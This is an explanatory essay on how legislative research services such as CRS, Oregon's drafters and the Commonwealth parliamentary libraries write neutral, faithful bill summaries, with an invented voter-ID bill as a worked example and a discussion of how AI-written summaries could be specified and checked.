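# Neutral and faithful summaries of political texts: what legislative research services can teach about specifying and checking AI summaries

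## What official bill summaries are, and what "neutral" and "faithful" mean

A bill summary is a short official account of what a bill would do. Legislatures publish summaries because bills are hard to read. Many bills consist largely of instructions for amending older laws, so readers cannot tell what would change without those laws at hand. The writers usually work for a legislative research service, a nonpartisan office that researches, drafts or summarises for all members of a legislature. In the United States Congress, that office is the Congressional Research Service (CRS), a department of the Library of Congress. Its analysts' job is awkward because the same few sentences have to serve both supporters and opponents of a bill.

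### Who writes them, and for whom

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has written bill summaries for Congress since 1935, according to the Library of Congress' *Spring Remote Project*. It was called the Legislative Reference Service until Congress renamed it in 1970, and it originally published the summaries in print. The first issue of its *Digest of public general bills with index* (1936), dated 18 January 1936, contained brief digests of public bills that committees had reported during the first session of the 74th Congress. The summaries are now on Congress.gov, the public website for federal legislation, with full coverage from 1973 and summaries of some earlier bills (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

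Title 2 of the U.S. Code requires CRS to prepare "summaries and digests of bills and resolutions of a public general nature", and to do so "without partisan bias". This duty does not begin with "upon request", as several of CRS's other duties do, so no member has to ask for a summary. The same law requires the Librarian of Congress to appoint CRS staff without regard to political affiliation.

In the Library of Congress' *A Congress.gov Interview with Barbara Perkins, Head, Legislative Analysis and Services Section*, Perkins describes a small team that works out what a bill does and puts the major points into plain English. She says the summaries are for Congress and its staff, and for any American who wants to take part in democracy. These audiences need different things, since a committee aide may want to know which section of law a bill amends, while a member of the public may never have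 heard of that section.

A bill that moves through Congress gets more than one summary. Congress.gov's *Glossary*, in a copy from 2017, describes the first as a short text that "objectively describes the measure's significant provisions" within a length limit. An older Library of Congress help page put that limit at about 250 words. After a committee reports the bill or a chamber passes it, the analysts write a longer account of its effect on programmes and current law, and they write a final one if the bill becomes law. Each summary is labelled with a date and the version of the bill it describes.

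State legislatures have similar arrangements for their bills. The Washington State Legislature's *Legislative Information Center* lists volumes of Senate and House bill digests for multiple sessions. In North Carolina, a university also summarizes bills. The UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for H 589 (2013-2014)* (2013) covers a voter identification law that both parties fought over.

### Bill summaries, policy analyses and ballot summaries

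A policy analysis examines whether a bill is wise, or what would probably follow from it. The U.S. Code covers this work in a separate paragraph from summaries. When a committee asks, CRS helps it determine the "advisability" of a proposal and estimate its "probable results". Another duty blurs the boundary a little, because CRS also writes memoranda on request that state the "purpose and effect" of bills awaiting a hearing.

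The Congressional Research Service (CRS) wrote both a summary and a separate analysis of the SAVE Act, a 2025 bill about voter registration. The summary, reprinted on Congress Docket's *SAVE Act* page, begins with the bill's central requirement, that people provide documentary proof of citizenship when they register to vote in federal elections. It then sets out what states could no longer do and which documents would count as proof. The analysis, *Safeguard American Voter Eligibility Act (SAVE Act, H.R. 22)* (2025), compares the bill with existing federal registration law and policy. It also notes that the House had already cleared the bill for consideration when it adopted its rules for the new Congress.

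A ballot summary is the official description of a measure that voters read in the voting booth or in a pamphlet. The stakes are higher than for a bill summary, because a congressional aide who doubts a bill summary can read the bill, while a voter in the booth may have no other information. In some states, people who object to a ballot summary can challenge it in court.

### Faithfulness, coverage and neutrality

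A summary is faithful when the source text, together with the law it amends, supports every statement in the summary. Coverage is the share of the text's important provisions that the summary mentions. A summary is neutral when it does not favour a side in what it includes, how it is worded or how it describes effects. Slant is a measurable departure from neutrality in one political direction.

The words "together with the law it amends" are needed because a summary may spell out what a bill states only by cross-reference, and that can't be checked against the bill alone. The U.S. Congress' *Laken Riley Act* (2025) requires the government to detain certain people accused of theft, identified partly as those "inadmissible under paragraph (6)(A), (6)(C), or (7)" of another provision. The CRS summary, reprinted on Congress Docket's *Laken Riley Act* page, describes them as people who are unlawfully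 present or who lacked the necessary documents when applying for admission.

A summary is also faithful only to a particular version of a text. The Congress Docket copy lists four offences, which are burglary, theft, larceny and shoplifting. An AI-written summary of the same act on BillTrack50, a public bill-tracking site, adds assault on a law enforcement officer and any crime resulting in death or serious bodily injury. The most likely explanation is that the two describe different versions, since the Senate amended the bill before passing it. A summary that was faithful in early January could mislead a reader by the end of the month.

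Somebody has to decide which provisions are important before counting how many of them a summary covers, and on a disputed bill the parties will often disagree about that too.

A summary can be strictly faithful to a bill and still not be neutral, because sponsors write the bill's text. The official title of the North Carolina bill began "An act to restore confidence in government", according to the UNC School of Government. A summary that opened with those words would quote the bill accurately but also repeat its supporters' main argument.

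### An invented bill and three summaries of it

The following voter identification bill is invented. It has four provisions:

1. A voter must show photo identification to vote in person.
2. The state gives a free identification card to anyone without one.
3. The bill repeals same-day registration, which lets a person register and vote on the same day.
4. The bill takes effect 60 days before the next general election.

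Summary A is unfaithful:

> The bill requires voters to show photo identification, whether they vote in person or by mail. It gives a free identification card to anyone without one, repeals same-day registration, and takes effect after the next general election.

Summary A covers all four provisions, but two of its statements are false. The bill has no rule about voting by mail, and it takes effect before the election. The first mistake makes the bill look stricter than it is and the second makes it look milder, so the summary has no obvious political slant.

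Summary B is faithful but slanted by omission:

> The bill requires voters to show photo identification when they vote in person. It gives a free identification card to anyone without one.

A checker who compared these sentences with the bill would find no error. But they omit the end of same-day registration and a start date that leaves voters 60 days to adjust before the election, the two provisions that opponents would probably raise first. The bill seems hard to object to because the reader sees only a requirement and the free card that helps voters meet it. If the writer restored the two missing provisions and dropped the free card, the summary would slant the other way. It would cover three of the four provisions instead of two but be no fairer, so a coverage score alone would not detect the slant.

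Summary C is faithful but slanted by wording:

> The bill bars people from voting in person unless they produce photo identification. It offers a free identification card to anyone without one, strips away same-day registration, and takes effect a mere 60 days before the next general election.

All four provisions appear, and each statement matches the bill. Barring people from voting unless they show identification is logically the same as requiring identification. The slant comes from the words "bars", "strips away" and "a mere". A supporter could slant the summary the other way by writing that the bill "secures" voting and closes a "loophole". The faithfulness of that version would be harder to judge, because "secures" comes close to claiming that the bill will work, and nothing in the bill's text can support that claim.

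### Three choices that every summariser makes

Anyone who summarises a bill has to choose which provisions to mention, which words to use for disputed things, and whether to state the bill's effects, and an instruction to "be neutral" doesn't settle any of these choices.

A 250-word summary must leave out most of a long bill, so even a scrupulous analyst has to choose which provisions to include. A writer can also select from facts outside the bill. When North Carolina's governor signed the 2013 law, his statement, reproduced in Vote Smart's *Governor McCrory Signs Popular Voter ID into Law*, presented the end of same-day registration as a step that "aligns" the state with the 37 that did not allow it. That count may well be correct, but it makes the change sound ordinary. An opponent could answer with an equally accurate figure, such as the number of people who had used same-day registration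 at the last election. A writer who keeps to the bill and the law it amends avoids choosing between such figures, but leaves out some context that readers might have found useful.

Wording is a problem wherever a bill concerns something that has a loaded term, meaning a word that one side uses and the other rejects. Four accounts of the Laken Riley Act show the range:

| Document | Words for the people concerned |
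|---|---|
| The act itself, from the U.S. Congress | "aliens" |
| The CRS summary, as reprinted by Congress Docket | "non-U.S. nationals (aliens under federal law)" |
| The AI-written summary on BillTrack50 | "non-citizens", and later "aliens" |

The fourth is a news report, Axios' *What to know about the Laken Riley Act* (2025), which uses "undocumented immigrants" in its opening lines and "non-U.S. nationals" further down. A fair argument for keeping the statute's word, "alien", is that Congress enacted it, it has a legal definition, and replacing it may change the meaning. The argument against is that many readers hear it as an insult, and that a summary which always adopts a bill's vocabulary lets its sponsors choose the words. CRS used a plainer phrase and put the legal term in brackets, so readers can still trace it to the statute. The result is clumsy, and someone who thinks "alien"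 is the only correct word may still see this as a concession.

Verbs need the same care as nouns. The summary on BillTrack50 describes the act as mainly about "strengthening immigration enforcement", and "strengthening" implies mild approval. The CRS text begins with the more neutral statement that the bill "requires" the Department of Homeland Security to detain certain people.

Effects are the hardest of the three, partly because the word has two meanings. A legal effect follows from the text. Under the invented bill, for example, a person who is not registered on election day can no longer register and vote that day. The *Glossary* uses the word in this sense when it refers to a measure's effect on "programs and current law". A predicted consequence, such as lower turnout or less fraud, depends on how people behave, so the text cannot establish it.

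The SAVE America Act, a later bill that would require photo identification at the polls as well as proof of citizenship, has drawn predictions of both kinds. The Office of Rep. Balderson's *SAVE America Act One pager*, a sheet for supporters, says the bill would "protect election integrity". The Brennan Center's *New SAVE Act Bills Would Still Block Millions of Americans from Voting* makes the opposing prediction in its title. According to The Regulatory Review's *Consequences of the SAVE America Act* (2026), voters with lower incomes and less education are more likely to lack the documents the bill requires, and some commentators have compared the resulting barriers to poll taxes. The bill's backers reject that reasoning as an insult to those voters.

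A summariser who adopts either prediction takes a side in the dispute. Leaving both out is safer and fits the statute's division between summary and analysis, but if the main objection to a bill is about its consequences, a summary confined to its provisions omits that objection. A writer could instead attribute an estimate to whoever made it, as Axios did when it reported a warning from federal immigration officials that the Laken Riley Act could affect 60,000 people. The writer would then have to choose whose estimates to include, which is again a problem of selection.

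### Why the question now concerns language models

Language models, AI systems that produce text from a prompt, already write summaries of this kind. In June 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary whose first line included "Claude responded", left over from Anthropic's chatbot. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* recounts the episode and reports that the staffer broke no House rule. Luna said that most staff use such tools. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and roughly half are now in use.

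Some offices have built their own tools instead of pasting text into a chatbot. In the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, Bryan Steil describes a tool that Representative Keith Self's team built to summarise introduced bills and recommend floor strategies, at a cost of less than a dollar per analysis. The public can also read machine-written summaries on sites such as BillTrack50. CRS still relies on its analysts because very few of the model-written summaries in its own trials met its standards.

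FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that Representative Morgan Griffith worried about partisan answers from chatbots at the hearing where CRS discussed those trials. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the House's version of Copilot declines requests to criticise a party, a politician or a political group. That rule guards against one sort of partisanship, but it would not stop summaries B and C, because they criticise nobody. A staffer who wants to prevent them has to tell the model how to make the three choices, and then check its summary against the bill.

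## The written rules for nonpartisan summaries

Legislative offices already have written instructions for their staff on how to summarize bills neutrally. These range from one paragraph to several pages, and they differ on how much a writer may say about a bill's effects. Oregon's are unusually specific, so they are a good place to start.

### Oregon's measure summaries

Oregon's House and Senate will not accept a bill for introduction unless an impartial summary comes with it. The rules for writing one are in the Oregon Legislature's *Measure Summaries* (2024), a chapter of the manual for bill drafters. Under these rules, a summary "is not an analysis" and should not argue favourably for the measure's effectiveness or merits, present its motives, intent or probable effect, repeat the text of its title, or inventory its contents.

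The rule bans only arguments in favour of a measure. The general requirement of impartiality presumably rules out arguments against it too, but the wording suggests that the legislature expected the pressure to come from sponsors. Anyone who copied this rule into instructions for a language model would have to add a ban on arguments against the measure, because the person prompting the model may oppose it.

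The ban on motives and the ban on repeating the title would each keep out the opening of North Carolina's voter identification act, "An act to restore confidence in government". Oregon's own titles are much drier. One from 2025, listed on BillTrack50, begins "Relating to the regulation of public property with respect to persons experiencing homelessness". For titles like that, the rule against repeating them probably does more to save space than to prevent slant.

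A summary may not be an inventory, so the drafter has to choose what to include. The legislature wants drafters to focus on "the important policy provisions" and describe them in the way that will best inform the reader, but it does not explain how to tell which provisions are important.

The chapter requires summaries to include effective dates, emergency clauses and criminal penalties, but makes civil penalties optional. When a bill creates a crime, the drafter must name the offence and its maximum penalty, which can be looked up in the statutes the chapter lists. One sample summary covers a new offence of public disturbance noise. It gives the maximum fine of $500 and adds that a repeat violation can, in some circumstances, bring 30 days' imprisonment and a $1,250 fine.

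Under this rule, a sponsor who doesn't want to publicize a prison term can't have it left out. But the maximum may be far above the usual sentence, which can make a minor offence look grave. The legislature seems aware of this problem, since it warns that penalties and dates should not "overshadow or distort" the other important provisions. Effective dates go in a separate paragraph at the end.

Drafters leave out the dollar amounts of appropriations unless the amount is central to the bill, as in a bill that only raises a fee. Instead, they describe the source of the money, the agency, the period or the purpose. A reader learns that an agency will receive money but not whether it is $10,000 or $10 million. The parties may disagree about exactly that figure, so the rule is neutral only in that it withholds the same information from everyone.

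The rules on wording are stricter. Each sentence begins with an active verb such as "permits" or "directs", with the measure as its implied subject. Starting with the verb leaves little room for commentary because it rules out introductory clauses such as "in response to rising fraud". Drafters also avoid adjectives "except when necessary to limit nouns", meaning to narrow what the nouns refer to. In a sample about recording conversations in public places, "unconcealed" limits "recording device", because the bill exempts only recordings made with a device that is not hidden. Adjectives such as "sensible" and "draconian" fail this test because they express an opinion without narrowing the noun. But a loaded adjective can also narrow a noun, as "illegal" does in "illegal immigrants".

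The chapter ends with a list of suggested verbs and their meanings, including these:

| Verb | Meaning in Oregon's list |
|---|---|
| Directs | A specified person or agency must act |
| Permits | A person or agency may act but need not |
| Requests | No sanction is likely to follow if nobody complies |
| Prohibits | The measure bans a specified action |
| Imposes | The measure sets a civil penalty |
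| Punishes | The measure sets a criminal penalty |
| Provides | A general term, for use only when no more precise verb fits |

The fixed meanings help keep summaries faithful. A reader who knows the list can tell from "requests" that an agency could probably ignore the bill without penalty. The list also helps keep summaries neutral, because it doesn't include "protects", "strengthens" or "guts". A drafter who wanted to write that a bill strengthens immigration enforcement would have to say what officials must do differently. But the list is only a convenience, and the legislature describes it as incomplete. The legislature's own samples use verbs that are not on the list, such as "revises", "expands" and "establishes".

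A marked-up copy of the chapter from the Oregon Legislature has an older sample on a more contested subject, voter registration. The bill directs county clerks to treat a registration as inactive if the voter has not voted for five years. Critics might call that a purge and supporters a clean-up, but the sample uses neither word. The copy also shows that the 2024 update removed an instruction to leave out "a", "an" and "the" but left the bans on argument, motive and probable effect unchanged.

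Oregon has no rule about disputed nouns. The title of the 2025 bill refers to "persons experiencing homelessness", while the plain-language digest that now opens each Oregon summary refers to "the homeless". Each phrase has readers who object to it, but Oregon's rules allow drafters to use either.

The rules also allow summaries that are neutral because they contain almost no information. One sample reads, in full, "Revises definition of 'occupational therapy assistant.'" That may be enough for a minor bill. If a bill revised the definition of "firearm", a sentence of the same form would also be neutral, but it would not tell readers whether the bill widened or narrowed the definition.

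### Pennsylvania, Colorado and Congress

Pennsylvania's rule is much shorter and concerns what readers can infer. The Pennsylvania Code's *Use and scope* covers the state Legislative Reference Bureau's "bill analyses", which are summaries of a bill's contents despite the name. It excludes the analyst's opinion of the bill's merits and requires the analyst to take great care that this opinion "is not discernible through a reading of his work". A summary that avoided every adjective but mentioned only a bill's unpopular provisions would follow Oregon's rules on wording and still break Pennsylvania's rule.

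A simple way to test a summary against the rule is to ask readers from both parties whether its author supports the bill. The summary passes if they can't tell or their guesses split evenly. The test would be imperfect, because partisan readers may see hostility in any text that doesn't praise their side.

Under Pennsylvania's rules, an analysis is "only the analyser's opinion of what the bill does", meaning its legal aspects. In the preface to the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *Colorado Legislative Drafting Manual* (2024), George Gopen, a Duke University professor, argues that however many reasonable readings a legal text has, there always seems to be at least one more. This complicates checking a summary for faithfulness, because a checker may mark a sentence as false when its writer has chosen a different reasonable reading of the clause.

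Colorado's Joint Rule 29 requires the same office to write a brief summary of every bill and concurrent resolution. Dahlberg's *Bill Summaries* describes how the office applies the rule. The summary describes how a bill would change existing statutes, rather than how the law would read afterwards. If it helps readers, the drafter explains the current law, including the substance of any statute that the bill repeals. Drafters avoid legal terms unless avoiding them would confuse or mislead. When summarizing a long bill, they group related changes and usually put the most important first, regardless of their order in the bill. They include numbers, dates and amounts where practical, so Colorado's drafters are more willing than Oregon's to give dollar figures.

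The advice on current law is probably the most valuable part. For the invented voter identification bill, an Oregon drafter could write only "Repeals same-day registration." A Colorado drafter could add that people can currently register and vote on the same day, so a reader new to the subject would know what the bill takes away. The advice on order is riskier. A summary that opens with the free identification card gives a different first impression from one that opens with the requirement to show it. The sponsor chooses what comes first if the summary follows the bill's order, while the drafter chooses if provisions are ranked by importance.

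The older Library of Congress help page, the one with the 250-word limit, called for CRS analysts to write an abstract that "objectively describes the measure's most significant provisions". The word "most", which is missing from the later glossary, requires analysts to rank provisions instead of just excluding trivial ones. Analysts described effects on current law only in the fuller digests they wrote after a committee or chamber had acted.

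The volume of work helps explain why the first version is so thin. CRS reported 6,500 bill summaries for the 2024 fiscal year, according to the First Branch Forecast newsletter article *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*. But the definition gives an analyst very little help with a disputed bill, because its only guidance on verbs, loaded terms and sponsors' claims is the word "objectively".

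### Services that report both sides

The parliamentary services of Britain, Australia and Canada write longer papers about bills that include the arguments. The House of Commons Library's *Parliamentary Research Handbook* (2017), a guide written with staff from other parts of the UK Parliament, accepts that complete impartiality in every user's eyes is "probably impossible". A briefing on a bill can cover why the government introduced it, which Oregon would treat as a motive and exclude. It can also report what the parties and other interested groups think about whether the policy will work, whether it might have unintended consequences, and whether it would burden one section of society more than others.

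Researchers should reflect at least the views of the government and the leading opposition parties. They attribute each comment so that readers do not mistake it for the researcher's own view. For subjects that depend more on values than on evidence, such as abortion, the Library suggests quoting the people involved directly.

Its advice on wording overlaps with Oregon's. Researchers should avoid colourful adjectives, and phrases such as "the most important" and "the origin of the problem", which often contain a contested claim. They should question a policy rather than condemn it. For example, a researcher may write that evidence suggests a proposal will not work, but should not call it "unjustified".

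The Library also warns against false balance, which means giving a marginal view the same weight as an established one to look fair. On climate change, for example, it says researchers should acknowledge the view of politicians who reject the scientific evidence "without giving it undue prominence". Giving each side the same number of sentences would break this rule.

The Australian Parliamentary Library's policy *Preparing and publishing Bills Digests* (2012) covers the Bills Digest, an independent paper on a bill before Parliament. It makes authors responsible for a "clear, independent and balanced summary" of the bill and the issues it raises. Readers should gain a solid understanding of the bill's "practical effect" if it passes.

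The best rule in this policy encourages the Library's authors to analyse a bill for themselves before reading the explanatory memorandum that comes with it. A memorandum is meant to help the bill pass and may not cover the bill's full impact. The same precaution would be easy to take with a language model, since whoever writes the prompt decides whether to include the sponsor's material, such as the memorandum or the minister's speech promoting a government bill.

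Digests also have fixed headings. The Australian Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest no. 78 2013–14* has one section for the positions of the government, other parties and independents, and another for those of major interest groups, so an author who omits the opposition's view leaves a visible gap. APO, an online collection of policy research, lists a 2026 digest of a draft bill on antisemitism, hate and extremism that still covers policy positions and stakeholder comments.

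Canada's legislative summaries include a bill's purpose and history, an analysis of its important clauses, and comments from interest groups and the media, according to the catalogue entry for the Library of Parliament's *Legislative summary*. As of 2000, the Library's researchers did not summarise tax measures, short, self-explanatory bills, or omnibus bills, which combine many subjects, according to its *Legislative Summaries* (2000). Omnibus bills are among the hardest to summarise fairly, because so much has to be left out. Excluding them spared the writers that problem, but left members without summaries of bills for which they probably needed them.

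Reporting both sides' arguments shows readers why people disagree about a bill. A digest of the invented bill could report that supporters expect less fraud and opponents expect fewer people to vote, without endorsing either prediction. A member who has to speak in a debate needs to know both arguments, and a list of the bill's provisions doesn't include them.

Reporting arguments makes a summary longer and also harder to write and check. The writer has to represent the speakers faithfully as well as the bill, so a checker needs the speeches and press releases too. The writer also has to decide whose views to include. If the minimum covers only the government and the leading opposition parties, a small party may be left out. The House of Commons Library's *Editorial policy* leaves decisions about what to include or omit to the authors and the Director of Research. Staff may use AI tools to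 find information or refine drafts, but not to make those decisions.

Verrier (2017) cites an evaluation of the Australian library service in which 11 per cent of the government members who replied were not always satisfied that its work was balanced and impartial. That figure covers all the service's information and advice, so it doesn't show whether members were dissatisfied with the digests in particular. But government members may well be the readers most likely to complain about digests, which are mostly about government bills and include critics' objections to them.

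### Whether a neutral summary may state effects

Oregon bans any account of a measure's "probable effect", while CRS's later digests described effects and Australian authors have to explain them. Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate legal effects, meaning what a bill would do to the law, from predicted consequences. Oregon's word "probable" suggests that the ban is on predictions, and its samples state legal effects in nearly every line. The changes to existing statutes covered in Colorado's summaries and the effects on current law covered in CRS's are also legal effects. None of these offices stops a writer from stating them.

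The remaining dispute is about predictions and a middle category that Australia's phrase "practical effect" seems to include. For example, the invented bill ends same-day registration, so anyone who would have registered on election day must register earlier or miss the vote.

The best argument for leaving predictions out is that readers can then check the whole summary against the bill and the law it amends, which they can't do with a prediction. A prediction also needs evidence and some account of its uncertainty, and a 250-word summary has no room for either. Without them, "may reduce turnout" would be an unsupported claim published under a nonpartisan office's name. Leaving predictions out also excludes each side's favourite, so the office does not have to choose between them.

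The best argument for including a bill's likely effects is that leaving them out can hurt one side more than the other. The text of some bills looks harmless, and the whole case against them concerns their effects. For example, BillTrack50's summary of Oregon's 2025 homelessness bill describes it as repealing a 2021 statute that set "objective reasonableness" as a statewide standard for city and county laws. A reader could understand that description and still not know how a city might treat someone sleeping in a park.

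People who take this view can also point to the history of CRS. First Branch Forecast argues that Congress created the modern service in 1970 to project the results of proposals, and that managers later retreated from that work. In a 2004 memorandum, CRS told staff to adopt "neutrality" when they spoke publicly, and staff objected that this meant reaching no conclusions. Kevin Kosar, a former analyst, recalled that for a time analysts were told not to end a report with a section called "conclusion". In 2012 CRS withdrew a report by Thomas Hungerford on the effects of tax proposals after some members of Congress disliked its findings. It later reissued the report with some language softened and the conclusions unchanged.

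This history covers specialists' reports and public remarks, and it comes from a newsletter that openly campaigns for reform at CRS. It gives good reason to let experts forecast in an analysis, but much weaker reason to put forecasts in a short bill summary, where the expert has no space to defend them.

The British and Australian practice of attributing opinions can protect a writer from accusations of bias, but a writer who does nothing else cannot warn readers that one side's estimate has no evidence behind it. In 2019 the president of the CRS staff union testified that reviewers had told some analysts to "focus only on what others have said".

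The House of Commons Library advises that researchers can generally draw strong conclusions, even about a proposal's possible impacts, when the evidence is good and the subject is not controversial. When the evidence is poor and the subject is controversial, it may be better to present the arguments and leave the conclusion to members. This is sensible advice for a long briefing, but it helps less with a disputed bill, which is controversial by definition. The parties may well disagree about the quality of the evidence too.

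For a short official summary, the case against predictions seems stronger. Explaining the current law, as Colorado does, makes up for much of what is lost by leaving out predictions, because a reader who knows what people can do now can often work out how the change would affect them. Every sentence can also still be checked. This method fails when a consequence depends on a number that is in neither the bill nor the statutes, such as how many voters lack photo identification. A longer paper can give an estimate and its source.

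### What a program or a trained reader can check

Anyone who applies these rules to a language model will also want to check whether its summaries follow them. The table sorts the main rules by what is needed to check them. Here, "program" means software that counts or matches text without judging its meaning.

| Rule | Source | What a check would take |
|---|---|---|
| **A program can check** | | |
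| About 250 words or fewer | Library of Congress | A word count |
| Each sentence opens with an active verb | Oregon Legislature | A grammar tool |
| No repetition of the title | Oregon Legislature | A comparison with the bill's title |
| Effective date in a final paragraph | Oregon Legislature | A search for the bill's date |
| Maximum penalty for any new crime | Oregon Legislature | A search for the figures, once someone has looked them up |
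| Sections for the parties and for interest groups | Australian Parliamentary Library | A search for the headings |
| **A trained reader can check** | | |
| Adjectives only where they limit a noun | Oregon Legislature | Judging what each adjective does |
| "Directs" for duties and "permits" for options | Oregon Legislature | Comparing each verb with the clause |
| No motives, intent or probable effect | Oregon Legislature | Separating legal effects from predictions |
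| The most significant provisions | Library of Congress | Ranking the provisions, preferably before reading the summary |
| Changes described against existing law | Dahlberg | Reading the statutes that the bill amends |
| No discernible opinion on the merits | Pennsylvania Code | Several readers with different politics |
| No undue weight for marginal views | House of Commons Library | Knowledge of the evidence on the subject |
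| **The rule only restates the goal** | | |
| "Impartial" | Oregon Legislature | Nothing specific |
| "Objectively describes" | Library of Congress | Nothing specific |
| "Balanced" | Australian Parliamentary Library | Nothing specific |
| "Non-partisan, reliable and timely" | Library of Parliament's *Research Publications* | Nothing specific, except for a deadline |

Some rules could go in either of the first two groups. For example, a program can find every dollar amount in an Oregon summary, but a reader has to decide whether each amount is central enough to the bill to keep.

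The three summaries of the invented bill are a fair test of the sorting. Summary C, the one with loaded wording, is the easiest to catch. "Mere" doesn't limit a noun, and a program could flag "strips away" because it is not on Oregon's list, which has the plain equivalent "repeals". A program would also reject summary B, because it has no effective date. If the writer added the date but still left out the end of same-day registration, the summary would pass, and only a reader who thought that provision important would object. Summary A has the wrong effective date, which a program could catch only by comparing the summary with the bill. Summary A also makes a false claim about voting by mail, which breaks no rule of form.

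A version that follows Oregon's form might read:

> The bill requires voters to show photo identification to vote in person. It directs the state to give a free identification card to anyone without one. It also repeals same-day registration. The bill takes effect 60 days before the next general election.

This is better than any of the three, but people would still argue about it. A supporter might want the free card to come first, and an opponent might want a sentence explaining what same-day registration allows. Oregon's rules do not settle either request.

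## How summary writers are trained, reviewed and corrected

Rules like Oregon's leave many decisions to the writer, so an office also needs suitable writers and someone to check their drafts. *Mix and Match*, published in the newsletter First Branch Forecast just after the June 2026 hearing on CRS and AI, reports that twelve analysts write CRS's bill summaries. The newsletter's writers knew of no public description of the workflow, but hearings, written answers to Congress and staff interviews reveal some of the steps.

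### From assignment to draft

An analyst first needs an official text. CRS sometimes waits for the Government Publishing Office to publish a document that is already available elsewhere, which can delay its work by hours or weeks. First Branch Forecast objects to this and points out that the Congressional Budget Office starts from whatever official source it can find. Waiting does, however, reduce the risk of summarising the wrong version.

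The team then has to decide which bills to summarise first. Karen Donfried, the director of CRS, told the Committee on House Administration that bills heading for a floor vote take priority. Other bills go into a backlog that Robert Newlen, then the interim director, called "huge" in the committee's *Legislative Proposals to Support Modernizing the Congressional Research Services* (2024). Thousands of bills get summaries late or not at all.

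It makes sense to first summarize the bills that members are about to vote on. But the majority's leaders largely control which bills reach the House floor, so the minority's bills probably wait longer for summaries. Nobody could detect this by reading the summaries, because it only affects which bills have one.

Analysts specialise by subject. Brandon Toth, an analyst, explains in the Library of Congress' *Congress.gov* (2022) that he writes summaries within his areas of expertise. The summaries must be "guided by the bill's text" but also easy for a wide audience to understand. The analysts also give each bill a policy area and link it to related bills.

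The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has software, the Text Analysis Program, that finds similar wording in different bills. In its written answers to Congress, *Majority Questions for the Record* (2023), CRS said the program would also make writing summaries more efficient. Presumably an analyst who learns that a bill closely matches one from the last Congress can start from the old summary. That would save time and help the team treat similar bills alike, but could carry over an old mistake. By May 2023 CRS was already using AI to summarise the most repetitive bills, such as those naming post offices.

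The workload limits how much checking is possible. CRS reported 6,500 summaries in the 2024 fiscal year. If the team had twelve analysts that year, each produced an average of about 540, or more than two every working day. A second reading of half an hour per summary would take 3,250 hours a year, nearly two full-time jobs.

### What the training covers

CRS does not appear to publish its training material for summary analysts. The analysts' backgrounds vary. Barbara Perkins, who leads the team, went to law school and worked for a New York firm, according to the Library of Congress. Toth spent several years in policy and issue advocacy at nonprofits. A former advocate may be especially good at spotting loaded terms, but may also have firm opinions about the bills.

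CRS must hire without regard to political affiliation, so it can't select for political balance, and all twelve analysts could vote for the same party without CRS having broken any rule.

Some training material for state legislative staff is public. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves legislators and their staff, offers a writing course. *Writing for a Legislative Audience*, a set of slides by Hoffman on the Connecticut legislature's website, advises staff to put the main point first, group related information into short chunks, and cut filler words and the passive voice. The text of the slides doesn't mention neutrality.

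Some of the advice affects neutrality anyway. Hoffman covers primacy and recency, the tendency to remember the beginning and end of a passage better than the middle, and labels part of a long sample paragraph the "twilight zone". If a summary of the invented voter identification bill mentioned the end of same-day registration in the middle, many readers could miss it. Cutting the passive voice helps with faithfulness because it shows who acts, as when "registrations are cancelled" becomes "county clerks cancel registrations".

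Other advice could introduce slant. Hoffman suggests headings that state a passage's conclusion, which helps busy readers but is risky when the parties dispute that conclusion. The sample paragraph, about community policing, reports what "proponents" believe and gives no critic's view. The exercise is about layout, but it could equally be used to teach balance.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Statement on Nonpartisanship* gives more direct guidance on neutrality. It applies to the Legislative Commissioners' Office and the fiscal analysis and research offices. Staff practise putting aside personal beliefs as a "discipline", and many of the examples concern where they sit or stand. At hearings they try to sit in a neutral place. During floor debates they do not stand directly beside a member, and they tell the ranking members that staff are available to them too.

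The rules on content are stricter. Staff must include all relevant data and not omit any "to help make a case". If the evidence on a policy is conflicting or inconclusive, they try to present each side fully. A reviewer applying the first rule would flag summary B, which leaves out the provisions opponents would raise, but only if the reviewer agreed that those provisions were relevant.

### What reviewers look for

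The CRS Editorial and Review Office reviews more than 30 forms of research products and presentations before release. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the office checks them for objectivity, authoritativeness, nonpartisanship, confidentiality, currency, accuracy and clarity. CRS does not specify whether bill summaries are among the products it reviews.

The first four are also among CRS's five core values, and the fifth is timeliness. Donfried acknowledged to the Committee on House Administration that these values can conflict. A congressional office with a very short deadline may get the most urgent facts instead of a fully cited memo, though she promised that whatever CRS sends will be accurate. The summary team faces a similar choice and, judging by its backlog, seems to prefer publishing late to publishing unchecked drafts.

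Peers, supervisors, division management and the review office all check CRS's research reports, according to testimony by the president of the staff union quoted in First Branch Forecast. CRS tracked these reviews on a paper "Product Clearance Form" until two divisions got an electronic version during the pandemic. CRS would struggle to put 6,500 summaries a year through four stages of review, so summaries probably get a lighter check.

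CRS's trials of language models provide the clearest evidence of what it expects from a summary. According to FedScoop, CRS judged the models' summaries on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Accuracy is close to faithfulness, relevance overlaps with coverage, and objectivity presumably includes neutrality. But CRS does not appear to have published definitions or a scoring guide, so outsiders cannot apply its standards.

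Supervisors also review written work as part of each employee's appraisal, which ends in one of five ratings. The Congressional Research Service says that feedback from congressional staff is not a formal part of the rating, but that supervisors take it into account. This is reasonable, since a complaint about slant may be correct, but it also gives analysts some reason to avoid annoying staff, which is easiest to do by being vague.

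The union president described this effect on research reports in 2019, testifying that authors were scaling back ambitious analysis because they expected management to object. Fisher (2019), a former CRS specialist, argued that Congress never meant to limit analysts to "neutral" reports. In bill summaries, the same caution might produce more sentences like the Oregon one about occupational therapy assistants.

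### Versions and corrections

The labels on CRS summaries give a date and a stage, such as "7/26/2002 – Passed House, amended". On an old help page, the Library of Congress told readers to also check the bill's status, in case Congress had acted since the date on the label.

These labels record changes to the bill, so they do not show whether an analyst has corrected a mistake in the summary. CRS does not appear to publish a log of corrections. Connecticut has a public policy on revisions. Its offices will not revise a document to "further a political agenda", but they accept feedback and may make changes after receiving new information and reviewing the work again.

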